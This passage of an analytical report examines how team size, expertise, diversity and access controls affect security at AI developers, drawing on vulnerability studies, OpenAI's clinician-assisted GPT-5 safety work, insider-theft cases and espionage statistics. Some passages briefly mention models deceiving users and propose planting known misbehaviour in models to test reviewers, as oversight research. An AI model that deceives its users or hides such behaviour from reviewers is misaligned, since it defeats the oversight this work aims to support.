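Attacking a model can also harm the people who do it. Kim and colleagues recruited 20 students and graduates of universities outside Seoul, whom South Koreans often stereotype as less able. Participants drew on their experience of discrimination to provoke biased answers. They reported stress and negative thoughts about their own group, although many felt empowered by the work. Because all 20 belonged to the group, the study cannot show whether outsiders would have found fewer flaws. Having members judge the answers instead of provoking them would not remove the burden, since they would still have to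 read the insults.

### Mental-health clinicians at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary-care practitioners, and reports measurements of how the model behaved afterwards. The clinicians wrote ideal responses, analysed and rated the models' answers, and advised on the general approach. OpenAI also produced detailed guides to good and bad responses, had outside experts review its definitions, and released an updated version of GPT-5 on 3 October 2025.

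OpenAI estimates from conversations with users that undesirable responses fell by 65 to 80 per cent between the August and October versions of GPT-5. The clinicians compared the October version with an older model, GPT-4o, and found smaller reductions. After reviewing more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations, they found that undesirable ones had fallen by 39 per cent for psychosis, mania and similar conditions, 52 per cent for self-harm and suicide, and 42 per cent for emotional reliance on AI.

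OpenAI calls these graders independent, but they came from its own network of clinicians, and some may have helped set the standards they graded against. OpenAI does not say whether the graders knew which model wrote each answer.

The comparison with GPT-4o also includes the effect of every other improvement in GPT-5. In an earlier post, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 used a new method of safety training and, at its launch in August, gave over 25 per cent fewer poor responses in mental-health emergencies. If that figure were comparable with the clinicians' 39 per cent, then for every 100 poor responses from GPT-4o, GPT-5 would have given about 75 in August and 61 after the October update. The update itself would then have reduced poor responses by only about 19 per cent from the August level.

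OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October versions, using other models as graders. The table shows each version's failure rate for some of the categories tested.

| Category | August failures | October failures | Change in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 72.7% | 7.4% | −90% |
| Emotional reliance | 49.3% | 2.4% | −95% |
| Self-harm: intent | 12.6% | 6.7% | −47% |
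| Self-harm: instructions | 19.5% | 11.0% | −44% |
| Sexual exploitation | 21.5% | 9.0% | −58% |
| Non-violent illicit acts | 28.0% | 20.0% | −29% |
| Extremism | 6.7% | 7.5% | +12% |

The largest improvements were in two areas where the clinicians had helped, as expected if their work was effective. But OpenAI had built the tests in both areas around cases that its existing models handled badly, so a new model that failed equally often, but on different cases, would also have appeared to improve. OpenAI used its guides to teach the model and to track its performance, so high scores partly reflect the model learning OpenAI's definition of a good response.

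The results for self-harm are harder to credit to the clinicians. Failures in the two self-harm categories fell by less than failures involving sexual exploitation, which the clinicians did not work on, so something else in the update probably made the model safer more generally. OpenAI had also begun redirecting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, which may have changed the mix of conversations behind its headline estimate.

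The clinicians probably improved the model's behaviour, because engineers alone could not easily have written a good response to someone with delusions. The size of their contribution is unknown. To measure it, OpenAI would have needed to train a second version of the model with the same number of examples and the same amount of testing, but with non-clinicians writing and rating the responses.

The clinicians agreed with one another on whether a response was desirable in 71 to 77 per cent of cases. Two people guessing at random would agree 50 per cent of the time if each judged half of all responses undesirable. A developer that consulted only one psychiatrist would be training its model partly on that person's opinion.

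## Records of software flaws and data breaches

Experiments such as those on raters and red teams last hours or weeks, but large software projects keep records for years. These records show who changed each file, who reviewed the change and which files later needed a security patch. Researchers use them to check whether the number and experience of the people involved predict where vulnerabilities appear, meaning flaws that an attacker can exploit. Nobody assigned developers to these files at random, so the records are clearer evidence that these factors correlate with vulnerabilities than of why they do.

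### Linus's law

In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, the programmer Eric Raymond argued that with enough testers and co-developers, people will quickly identify almost any problem, and the fix will be obvious to someone. He summarised this as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" and called it Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel.

Fred Brooks warned in *The Mythical Man-Month* that newcomers need training and that people who work on the same code have to keep one another informed. A group of N people contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so growing from 3 people to 9 raises the number of pairs from 3 to 36. Brooks was writing about late projects, but Meneely suggested in *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security* (2011) that the same reasoning might apply to vulnerabilities.

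Raymond and Brooks could both be right, because a person can find flaws in a file by reading it but can add them only by changing it.

### Many developers, more vulnerable files

Meneely and Williams (2009) tested Linus's law on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, in *Secure open source collaboration*. They repeated the test on the programming language PHP and on Wireshark, a tool for inspecting network traffic, in *Strengthening the empirical analysis of the relationship between Linus' Law and software security* (2010). For each file, they counted the developers who had changed it in the 16 to 24 months before a release, then checked whether anyone had found a vulnerability in it in the years after the release. The count stopped at the release so that later patches could not inflate it.

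In all three projects, vulnerable files had more developers on average than other files, with 5.0 against 2.2 in Linux, 6 against 1 in PHP, and 6 against 3 in Wireshark. The table uses Meneely's thresholds, which he chose to select roughly the top tenth of files. The last two columns are calculated from his figures. An odds ratio of 8 means that the odds of a file being vulnerable were eight times as high at or above the threshold as below it.

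| Project | Files | Threshold | Vulnerable at or above threshold | Vulnerable below threshold | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 10,454 | 4 developers | 11.2% | 1.5% | 8 |
| PHP | 776 | 5 developers | 31.0% | 2.3% | 19 |
| Wireshark | 2,541 | 5 developers | 11.4% | 1.3% | 10 |

The association is stronger with a higher threshold for the number of developers per file. In Linux, 44.4 per cent of files with nine or more developers were vulnerable, compared with 2.9 per cent of the rest, an odds ratio of about 27. But only 9.5 per cent of all vulnerable files had nine or more developers.

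Files that separate groups had worked on were also more often vulnerable. Meneely and Williams drew a network linking developers who had changed the same file within a month, then counted how many of the shortest routes between developers ran through each link. A link that joins two otherwise separate groups carries many of these routes. In Linux, the highest count for a file averaged 124 for vulnerable files and 18 for the others, and vulnerable files also had the higher average in PHP and Wireshark. If poor contact between groups causes some of these flaws, a company could reduce them without hiring anyone, for example by having its research and product engineers talk to each other when both edit the code that controls access to model weights.

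The number of changes to a file predicted vulnerabilities about as well as the number of developers who worked on it. In Linux, 12.8 per cent of files with nine or more changes were vulnerable, and they included 54.8 per cent of all vulnerable files. For files with four or more developers, the figures were 11.2 and 53.0 per cent. More changes create more chances for error, however many people make them, and Meneely's comparison did not adjust for the number of changes or the length of the file. He also cites a study of ordinary faults in a large industrial system, in which a model that ignored developers selected a fifth of the files, and these contained 83.9 per cent of the faults. Adding information about developers raised this to 84.9 per cent.

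Developer counts can still help a manager decide which files to inspect, without assuming that taking developers off a file would make it safer. Meneely built a model on two of the projects and applied it to the third. By flagging 7.5 per cent of all files, the model found an average of 42 per cent of the vulnerable ones.

Some of the files counted as sound probably had undiscovered flaws. *Evaluating a Suite of Developer Activity Metrics as Measures of Security Vulnerabilities* (Meneely and Williams, 2008), an earlier report on the same Linux release, listed 205 vulnerable files, and by 2010 the total was 284. If busy files get more attention after release, people will find more of their flaws, which would exaggerate the link between vulnerabilities and the number of developers.

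### More reviewers or more experienced ones

Raymond's claim was mainly about finding flaws, so reviewers offer a fairer test of it than authors do. *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities* (Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues, 2014) examined 159,254 code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities discovered after release in Chromium, the open-source project on which Google's Chrome browser is based. Files reviewed by more developers were more likely to be vulnerable, even after the researchers allowed for file size. Files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had taken part in earlier reviews that fixed vulnerabilities.

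Maintainers may ask more people to check the code that worries them most, so the first result does not show that extra reviewers do harm. Suppose a project has 900 routine files and 100 risky ones. With few reviewers, 2 per cent of the routine files and 20 per cent of the risky ones are vulnerable, and extra reviewers halve both figures. The maintainers assign extra reviewers to 90 routine files and 80 risky ones. About 5.2 per cent of the heavily reviewed files will then be vulnerable, compared with 2.4 per cent of the others, even though the extra reviewers halved the risk in the files they checked.

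Allowing for file size removes only some of this distortion. A short file that checks passwords may be more dangerous than a long one that draws menus. *Do Bugs Foreshadow Vulnerabilities?*, a study of 703 vulnerabilities in Chromium, found that the numbers of features and earlier security bugs also helped predict vulnerabilities, although the associations were weak overall. The number of reviewers may partly reflect such risks.

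The result for experienced reviewers is harder to explain away like this. If maintainers send the riskiest changes to reviewers who know about security, their files should look worse than average. Those files looked better, so the true benefit may be larger than the records suggest. It could also be smaller, because experienced reviewers may work on files whose worst flaws someone has already fixed.

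A smaller study of Chromium also suggests that having more reviewers helps. In *A security perspective on code review*, di Biase, Bruntink and Bacchelli (2016) traced 114 registered security issues and 71 missed ones through the project's history. They found initial evidence that reviews with more than two reviewers were better at finding security issues. Every case involves a flaw that someone could have caught, so the comparison avoids part of the difficulty with risky files. However, the sample is small, and the third reviewer may often be a specialist whom the first two asked for help.

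Only about 1 per cent of the reviewers' comments in that study dealt with security. Adding reviewers does little for security if they are checking something else. In 2015, after several serious flaws were found in widely used open-source software, Jim Zemlin of the Linux Foundation asked why Linus's law had not prevented them. "In these cases the eyeballs weren't really looking," he said, according to Internet News' *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security* (2015).

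The earlier formula for the chance that at least one of n reviewers notices a flaw, 1 − (1 − d)^n, assumes that each reviewer's chance d stays the same as the group grows. If people look less carefully because they expect others to check, d will fall. Two reviewers who each have a 10 per cent chance of noticing a flaw have a 19 per cent chance between them, while six reviewers with a 3 per cent chance each have only about 17 per cent. One reviewer experienced enough to have a 25 per cent chance would do better than either group.

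A project's total number of developers is a poor guide to how many have experience with security vulnerabilities. In *Characterizing and Understanding Software Developer Networks in Security Development*, Wang and Nagappan examined 1.8 million changes in nine large projects. The share of developers who had introduced or fixed a vulnerability was 4 per cent on Node.js, 19 per cent on Linux and 50 per cent on FreeBSD. The share who had fixed one is probably lower, because these figures include developers who had only introduced one.

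*Who Writes the Bugs?*, Qu's recent analysis of 125,000 bugs in the Linux kernel, also emphasises individuals. Qu identified 117 "super-reviewers" who fixed bugs after an average of 1.1 years, compared with 2.1 years for all bugs. The difference is partly circular, because she defined super-reviewers as people with at least 100 fixes and an average at least 20 per cent below the overall one. Two of the fastest worked mainly on Intel's graphics code, which also has strong automated testing. The analysis appeared on a venture-capital firm's website and covers all kinds of bugs, not only vulnerabilities.

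Qu also found that bugs lasted 0.88 years when their own authors fixed them and 2.59 years when someone else did. She concluded that developers should keep responsibility for their code. That seems sensible, but some of the difference would appear even if authors were no better than their colleagues at finding old bugs. Authors tend to notice mistakes soon after making them, and the longer a bug survives, the more likely its author has moved on.

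### Organisation and failures in Windows Vista

Companies can assign people to code in ways that open-source projects cannot. In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (2008), Nagappan, Murphy and Basili studied Microsoft's Windows Vista, which had more than 50 million lines of code in 3,404 binaries (compiled program files). They used eight measures to predict which binaries would be prone to failure in the first six months after release.

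Three of the measures count the engineers who had edited a binary, the engineers among them who had since left the company, and the edits. The other five describe how the work was spread over the company's hierarchy. For example, one records the lowest level at which a single manager's staff had made more than 75 per cent of the edits. The researchers expected fewer failures where that manager was further down the hierarchy, because responsibility would be more concentrated.

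They compared these measures with five better-known ways of predicting failures. Precision is the share of flagged binaries that were failure-prone, and recall is the share of failure-prone binaries that the model flagged.

| Basis of prediction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Amount of code changed | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Complexity of the code | 79.3% | 66.0% |
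| Dependencies between binaries | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Share of code covered by tests | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

The organisational model did best on both counts, but part of its success may have little to do with organisation, because it includes the number of edits, which also appears in the model based on code changes. The table shows how well the eight measures predict failures together, so a manager cannot use it to decide whether to reduce the number of engineers, retain more of them or redraw the reporting lines. A reorganisation could change all five measures of hierarchy even if every engineer stayed in place. Nagappan and colleagues did not use data on nationality, age or sex, so their results are not evidence about the effects of demographic diversity.

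The researchers did record the engineers' experience. An average of 31 engineers worked on each binary that dated from an earlier version of Windows. Of those 31, only two had worked on the same binary for Windows Server 2003, and 14 had never contributed code to a released version of Windows. The researchers published these figures as a baseline for other projects and did not test whether binaries with more experienced engineers failed less often.

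Bird, Nagappan and colleagues also studied Vista in *Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality?* They compared components built by people in one place with those built by people in different buildings, regions or continents. According to Meneely, they generally found no significant difference in failures after release.

The speed of hiring may matter too. Meneely describes a study he did with Cisco that followed one product's team over time. A larger team and steady growth tended to precede periods of better quality, while accelerating growth tended to precede periods of worse quality. The study covered only one project, and a company might speed up hiring because its product is already in trouble. But the result fits Brooks's point about training better than the idea that a large team is always worse.

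The Vista results concern failures, not vulnerabilities. Wang and Nagappan concluded that vulnerabilities and other bugs usually come from different changes to the code, because in every project fewer than 10 per cent of the changes that introduced either kind of flaw introduced both. In Linux, however, about 17,100 changes introduced vulnerabilities and 313,800 introduced other bugs, so the overlap could not have exceeded 5.4 per cent even if every change that introduced a vulnerability had also introduced another bug. The low overlap is therefore almost no evidence about whether the Vista results would hold for vulnerabilities.

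### Executives, boards and data breaches

Research on data breaches covers executives and boards rather than engineers. Haislip, Lim and Pinsker (2017), in *Do the Roles of the CEO and CFO Differ*, studied breaches reported from 2005 to 2013 by companies in the S&P 1500, an index of listed US companies. Companies were more likely to report a breach if their chief executive had expertise in information technology (IT) or their board had a technology committee, and less likely if their chief financial officer had IT expertise.

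Haislip and colleagues attributed the higher number of reported breaches under technically minded chief executives to better detection, and the lower number under expert finance chiefs to better prevention. Reported breaches alone cannot confirm either explanation. Attackers might target companies with technically minded chief executives more often, and expert finance chiefs might be quicker to decide that an incident need not be disclosed.

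The number of breaches a company reports is the number that occur, multiplied by the share it detects and the share of those it discloses. Suppose a new security team raises detection from 50 to 75 per cent and disclosure stays the same. Reported breaches will fall only if actual breaches fall by more than a third. If the team prevents a quarter of all breaches, the company will report 12.5 per cent more breaches than before and look less secure.

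The same three researchers later found the opposite for chief executives. In their journal paper, *The Impact of Executives' IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches* (2021), which covers breaches from 2005 to 2017, chief executives with IT expertise were associated with fewer breaches. They argued that one executive cannot reduce the risk alone and that the top managers share responsibility for it. Because the finding changed direction between two versions of the research, it is weak support for choosing a chief executive for their IT expertise.

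Technical leaders may also change how much there is to attack. Wang, Ngai and colleagues (2023) argue in *Information Technology Innovativeness and Data-Breach Risk* that adopting new technology leaves employees less certain about what to do and gives attackers more ways in. If executives with IT expertise adopt new systems sooner, their companies could have more breaches even if those executives manage each system better. AI developers adopt new systems constantly, so having more breaches than slower-moving companies would not necessarily mean that they manage each system worse.

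These difficulties would also affect a study of board diversity or of companies with a security executive. A diverse board might ask more questions about incidents, and the company might then find and report more of them. Larger companies may have more diverse boards and more data worth stealing. Companies may also appoint a security executive only after a breach. Researchers could reduce these problems by following the same companies before and after an appointment and by counting breaches that outsiders discover, since that count depends less on the company's ability to detect breaches.

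### Expertise, numbers and variety at an AI developer

Across these records, experience of fixing vulnerabilities is the factor most clearly linked to safer code. The evidence on team size is mixed. Files with more authors and reviewers are more often vulnerable, but reviews with more than two reviewers seem to catch more flaws, and at Cisco better quality followed a larger team. An AI developer adding one more reviewer for the code that protects its model weights would do better to choose someone who has fixed similar flaws than another generalist.

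Linus's law is less useful to a company with private code than to Linux, because outsiders cannot read the code. The company has to choose its reviewers, and any reviewer with access to sensitive systems could steal from them. AI agents also make author counts harder to interpret, since one model may have written almost all of a file that lists nine human authors.

The records offer little evidence about the effect of mixing disciplines. Meneely and Williams studied mostly small coding mistakes, such as letting a program write past the end of its allotted memory, which an experienced programmer is the obvious person to catch. But according to experts whom Meneely cites, about half of all vulnerabilities arise in a system's design. A lawyer or psychologist would be unlikely to notice a memory error but might see that a design lets customer-support staff read users' conversations, or that a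 tired employee could be tricked into approving a login.

These data apply even less directly to alignment. When a model deceives its users, there may be no faulty line of code to patch and no file whose reviewers a researcher could count. Experience of vulnerabilities seems to have helped reviewers in Chromium, but nobody knows whether experience of earlier alignment failures would help in the same way. A developer could test this by planting known misbehaviour in a set of models and randomly assigning groups of reviewers to them. Some groups would get an extra reviewer who had investigated such failures, some an extra reviewer from another discipline, and some an extra engineer.

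## Records of leaks and espionage by insiders

An insider can steal a secret without exploiting a software flaw, so court papers and studies of espionage are better evidence about such thefts than records of vulnerabilities, though they cover only people who were caught. In the simple model of leaks, the risk depends on how many people have access and how likely each of them is to leak. A company can count the people with access. To hire people who are less likely to leak, it would need to know what distinguishes future leakers from everyone else.

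### Three cases at AI companies

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019 and gave him access to confidential information about its AI supercomputers. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors alleged that he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them together. While still at Google, Ding founded his own company in China, and an intern used Ding's badge to make it look as if he was in the office.

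According to the 2024 indictment, Google discovered the extent of Ding's copying in late December 2023, about 19 months after it began. Google staff searched his network activity records after the company learned that he had appeared at an investors' conference in Beijing as the head of a Chinese company.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. The judge threw out the espionage counts in August. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he ruled prosecutors had not proved Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison for the thefts. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google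 engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Xuechen Li had much wider access at Elon Musk's xAI, which he joined in February 2024 as one of about 20 initial engineers. According to PPC Land, xAI's complaint alleges that he worked on components across all its technology and uploaded confidential data to personal storage in July 2025, three days before resigning to join OpenAI. Li had recently sold about $7 million of xAI shares. The company also claims that he admitted the theft in writing with a lawyer present, according to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025).

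A court granted xAI a temporary restraining order after finding that its claim against Li was likely to succeed, as the law firm Beck Reed Riden notes. Li denies wrongdoing, and the case was still open in June 2026, according to LatestLY's *Elon Musk Loses Lawsuit*. That month, a judge dismissed xAI's separate suit against OpenAI for the second time. She held that asking a new employee about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

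Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. Prosecutors allege that in late September 2026 he hid an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. He was not authorised to take part in meetings there, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI staff found the recorder about two days later and set up a camera. On 5 October it filmed Alfozan looking behind the television, according to Kikar HaShabbat's *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב*, an Israeli news report on the complaint. That day security staff also found a similar recorder in a bag he had left in another room, along with his wallet and identity card.

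OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). In October prosecutors charged him only with illegal recording, not with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. They later alleged that he had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential documents, according to Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026). CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that they also cited messages in which a member of the Saudi royal family urged him to join an AI project in Saudi Arabia. His lawyer denies the suggestion of foreign espionage.

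All three men allegedly moved files to personal storage, and all were planning or considering leaving for another employer or country. None is publicly alleged to have stolen model weights. Their cases differ most in access. Li could reach almost everything, while Alfozan would not have been among the people entitled to hear the meetings he allegedly tried to record. A company that counts only the people authorised to know a secret will therefore underestimate how many could learn it.

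Insiders can also steal confidential material without a foreign government's involvement. OpenAI has accused a former employee of taking files about an unreleased product to Apple (Berg, 2026, *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*).

### Origin, motive and length of service

Studies of espionage cover far more people than the AI cases, but most of those people took government secrets. Katherine Herbig (2008), in *Changes in Espionage by Americans*, examined 173 US citizens who spied between 1947 and 2007. She wrote it for PERSEREC, a US Defense Department centre that studies how to vet people for sensitive work.

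Spies who began after 1990 were more likely than earlier ones to be naturalised citizens or to have ties abroad, and more likely to be motivated by divided loyalties. Eighty per cent of them received no payment, which suggests that money mattered less than expected. Two thirds volunteered, so looking only for staff whom foreign agents had approached would have missed most of them. Thirty-seven per cent had no security clearance, which suggests that a list of authorised people would omit some potential spies.

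Herbig compared later spies with earlier ones, not with colleagues who did not spy. Naturalised citizens also became a larger share of the American population over the period, so their growing share among spies does not by itself show that naturalised citizens had become more likely to spy.

Evidence on length of service has a similar weakness. Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure reviewed about 120 cases in its *Insider Data Collection Study* (2013), and most of the insiders had worked for their organisation for less than five years. Ding, Li and Alfozan fit this pattern, but at a company that hired most of its staff in the past five years, so would most of the people who have never stolen anything. Only 6 per cent of the insiders in the study had joined intending to abuse their access, while 76 per cent decided to do so by themselves after joining, so checks at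 the time of hiring could not have detected their intention.

In *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, Alex Nowrasteh (2021) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counted 1,485 people identified as having spied or committed related crimes in the United States from 1990 to 2019. Of these, 890 were born abroad, 583 were born in the United States, and 12 were of unknown origin.

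The country averaged roughly 34 million foreign-born and 255 million native-born residents over those 30 years. Dividing the counts by these populations gives a yearly rate of about 1 in 1.1 million for the foreign-born and 1 in 13 million for the native-born. The foreign-born rate is about 11 times the native-born rate.

### Why birthplace is a poor guide to one person

Frontier developers are more attractive targets than an average workplace, so this example assumes that the risk among their staff is much higher, but that the ratio of 11 between foreign-born and native-born employees still holds. In a hypothetical group of companies, 4,000 employees were born abroad and 6,000 in the United States. Each year, 11 in 10,000 of the foreign-born employees and 1 in 10,000 of the native-born steal secrets.

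The companies should then expect 4.4 foreign-born thieves and 0.6 native-born ones a year. Nearly nine in ten thieves are foreign-born, but only about one foreign-born employee in 900 is a thief. A manager who suspected a colleague only for being foreign-born would be wrong more than 99.8 per cent of the time. The two groups have different rates of theft, but almost no one in either group steals.

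Conduct can be a much better guide to who is a thief. Suppose that 5 of a company's 10,000 employees are thieves, and that in a given year 80 per cent of thieves move large amounts of company data to personal accounts, while 1 per cent of honest employees do so for innocent reasons. An alarm for such transfers would flag about 4 thieves and 100 honest people, so about one flagged person in 26 would be a thief. That proportion is still too low to justify dismissing anyone without an investigation, but the number of people flagged is small enough to investigate them all.

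Excluding all foreign-born employees could still reduce theft. If the invented companies replaced all 4,000 of them with native-born employees, the expected number of thieves would fall from 5 a year to 1. If the companies instead dismissed no one but limited access to 1,000 people, chosen without regard to birthplace, the expected number of thieves with access would be 0.5. On these numbers, restricting access protects confidentiality better than excluding foreign-born employees.

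The ratio of 11 may also exaggerate the true difference. Investigators who believe foreigners are more dangerous will watch them more closely and catch a larger share of the spies among them. If they caught 40 per cent of foreign-born spies and 10 per cent of native-born ones, the real ratio would be just under 3. A foreign government that could no longer place its own citizens in a company might recruit more Americans instead. In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen who had worked at Twitter, of spying for Saudi Arabia.

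### The dispute over foreign-born staff

People who favour tighter limits can point to the gap in Nowrasteh's counts and a reason for it. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires its citizens to assist state intelligence work, and a government can threaten an employee's relatives who still live in the country. An honest employee might therefore become a risk without any change in loyalty.

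China also recruits openly. In charges filed in 2025, the Department of Justice alleged that Ding had applied to a Chinese talent programme and promised to help bring the country's computing infrastructure up to international standards. According to the US National Academies' *National Science, Technology, and Security Roundtable Capstone* (2025), a speaker at one of their workshops said there was evidence that such programmes had been effective.

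Some of the other evidence is weaker than it first appears. California Insider reports that in 2020 the FBI's director said the bureau was opening a China-related counterintelligence case about every ten hours. But many investigations end without a conviction, and the number opened depends partly on where the FBI looks. FDD's *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026) treated Ding's conviction in January as proof of theft for the Chinese government, but the judge has since overturned that part of the verdict.

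Opponents of exclusion point out that the industry depends heavily on these employees. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ many foreign nationals, and China supplies much of the world's top AI talent, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*. MacroPolo, a research group that studied China's economy, estimated in its *Global AI Talent Tracker* that 38 per cent of top AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. Losing even some of those with Chinese first degrees would leave gaps that domestic hiring could not quickly fill.

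Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, argues that nationality-based exclusion would also push talent elsewhere and speed up China's own development, though he accepts tighter controls in sensitive areas. The Federation of American Scientists makes the related argument that scientists whom the government refuses to fund on security grounds keep their ideas, and that a few may take them to a hostile government. This risk is plausible but hard to measure, and an AI engineer who has already seen confidential work might take details of that work as well as ideas.

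There is better evidence of discrimination and its effects. The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, set out to prosecute economic espionage. *MIT Technology Review* found in 2021 that nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and that only about a quarter of those charged had been convicted. In *Caught in the crossfire*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and found that 61 per cent had thought about leaving the United States. The initiative had frightened many people who had stolen nothing, although those who thought about leaving may not have left, and people who felt strongly may have been more likely to answer the survey.

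In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, the order reportedly followed warnings about a way around the models' safeguards rather than about spying by staff. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone, and its own foreign employees lost access too. Two weeks later the department exempted those employees from the rule for Mythos 5, and it soon lifted the controls altogether.

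*Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) argues that the government should instead publish a framework for vetting people according to risk. It notes that a presidential memorandum from the same month already offers companies help vetting staff.

Nationality rules can also miss the people they are meant to stop. US export regulations do not count permanent residents as foreign persons. Ding became a permanent resident in 2021, the year before the uploads began, and Alfozan has been one since 2020. A rule using this definition would have let both men keep their access while shutting out newly arrived colleagues who had done nothing wrong. The case for extra checks on everyone in sensitive posts seems much stronger than the case for excluding foreigners.

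### Los Alamos and compartmentalisation

A company can also limit what each employee knows. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project, wanted people to know only what their jobs required, a practice called compartmentalisation. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, persuaded him to relax it there. Scientists with the right clearance could discuss one another's problems, and many attended a weekly colloquium on the laboratory's work.

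Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, arrived at Los Alamos in 1944, passed details of the atomic bomb to Soviet intelligence, and confessed in 1950. Open discussion among the scientists there probably helped him learn more than he otherwise would have. But he worked on implosion, the method of detonating the plutonium bomb, so even strict compartmentalisation would have left him with some of the most valuable secrets.

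Excluding foreigners from Los Alamos would have stopped Fuchs, but not Theodore Hall or David Greenglass, who were born in New York and also gave the laboratory's secrets to the Soviet Union. It would have kept out Hans Bethe, the German-born head of the theoretical division, and the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi.

Secrecy created a danger at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee plant that enriched uranium for the atomic bomb, according to Richard Feynman's *Los Alamos from Below* (1976). The army had not told the plant's staff what the uranium was for. They did not know that water slows neutrons, so a much smaller amount of enriched uranium can start a chain reaction in solution than when dry. Emilio Segrè, a physicist visiting from Los Alamos, noticed that they were handling it in a way that could become deadly. Oppenheimer told Feynman, who also worked at Los Alamos, to insist that the plant could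 not be safe unless its staff understood the danger, and Feynman then went to Oak Ridge to explain the physics.

The people closest to the hazard could not recognise it, but an outsider with the right knowledge saw it on a visit. An AI developer could make the same mistake by not telling the engineers running a new model about deceptive behaviour its safety researchers had seen in tests.

### Fewer people with access to model weights

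*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the American research institute RAND, applies the same principle to AI. It recommends that developers keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and give fewer people access to them. It also recommends programmes to detect insider threats, and interfaces that let people use a model without being able to copy it.

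Developers have adopted some of these measures. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it described a rule that two people must authorise access to model weights, and limits on how fast data can leave its systems. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had allowed only staff cleared to know about one new model to discuss it in shared offices. OpenAI also trains employees to wipe whiteboards and be suspicious of strangers who ask about their work, according to Mint.

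A two-person rule can reduce the risk without removing many people. The table again uses the invented figure of a 0.5 per cent chance that any one person will try to steal the weights in a year. The calculations are based on the assumptions that people act independently and that a theft under the rule succeeds if at least two of them are willing.

| People with access | Yearly risk if one person can copy the weights | Yearly risk if two must cooperate |
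|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 10% | 0.4% |
| 50 | 22% | 2.6% |
| 100 | 39% | 9% |

Fifty people under a two-person rule present about half the risk of ten people who can each act alone. In the earlier illustration, a group of 50 reviewers had a 99 per cent chance of noticing a flaw, compared with 65 per cent for a group of ten. A developer that can enforce the rule may therefore need to give up less scrutiny than one that relies on having fewer people.

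The true risk could be higher than the figures in the table. A busy colleague might approve a request without reading it, in which case one thief would be enough. A dispute that angers the whole staff could make several people willing to steal at once. The risk could also be lower, because two willing people might never discover each other.

A two-person rule for model weights protects files better than ideas. A researcher who knows why a training method works can take that knowledge to a competitor without copying anything, and sharing it with fewer people would slow the research. The rule also would not have stopped someone from leaving a recorder behind a television.

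If a company has to reduce access sharply, who keeps it matters more. The engineers who built a model are likely to miss the same flaws as each other, so the company would do better to give a few of the remaining places to people who investigate deceptive behaviour.

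## Interviews, surveys and publication records

Giving a specialist access to a model does little good if colleagues ignore the specialist's findings. Code histories and court papers seldom show how a team responded to a warning, so researchers have interviewed people who give such warnings. Interviews can show how someone noticed a problem, whom they told and what happened next. They cannot establish how often such cases occur or whether the warning improved the finished system.

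### What practitioners credit to diversity

In June and July 2024, de Souza Santos and colleagues interviewed 25 people working on four AI projects at a software company in Brazil and Portugal. The projects were a sign-language translator, predictive models for an oil and gas company, an educational use of language models, and facial recognition for a cosmetics company. Ten participants were data scientists, and most of the others were designers, testers or programmers.

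The researchers sorted the answers into six roles that diversity plays in finding and reducing bias. The table gives an example of each role and separates accounts of what a team did from opinions about what diverse teams do.

| Role of diversity | Example from a participant | Event or opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing in more perspectives | A deaf colleague's presence led the team to rethink how people would interact with the system | Event |
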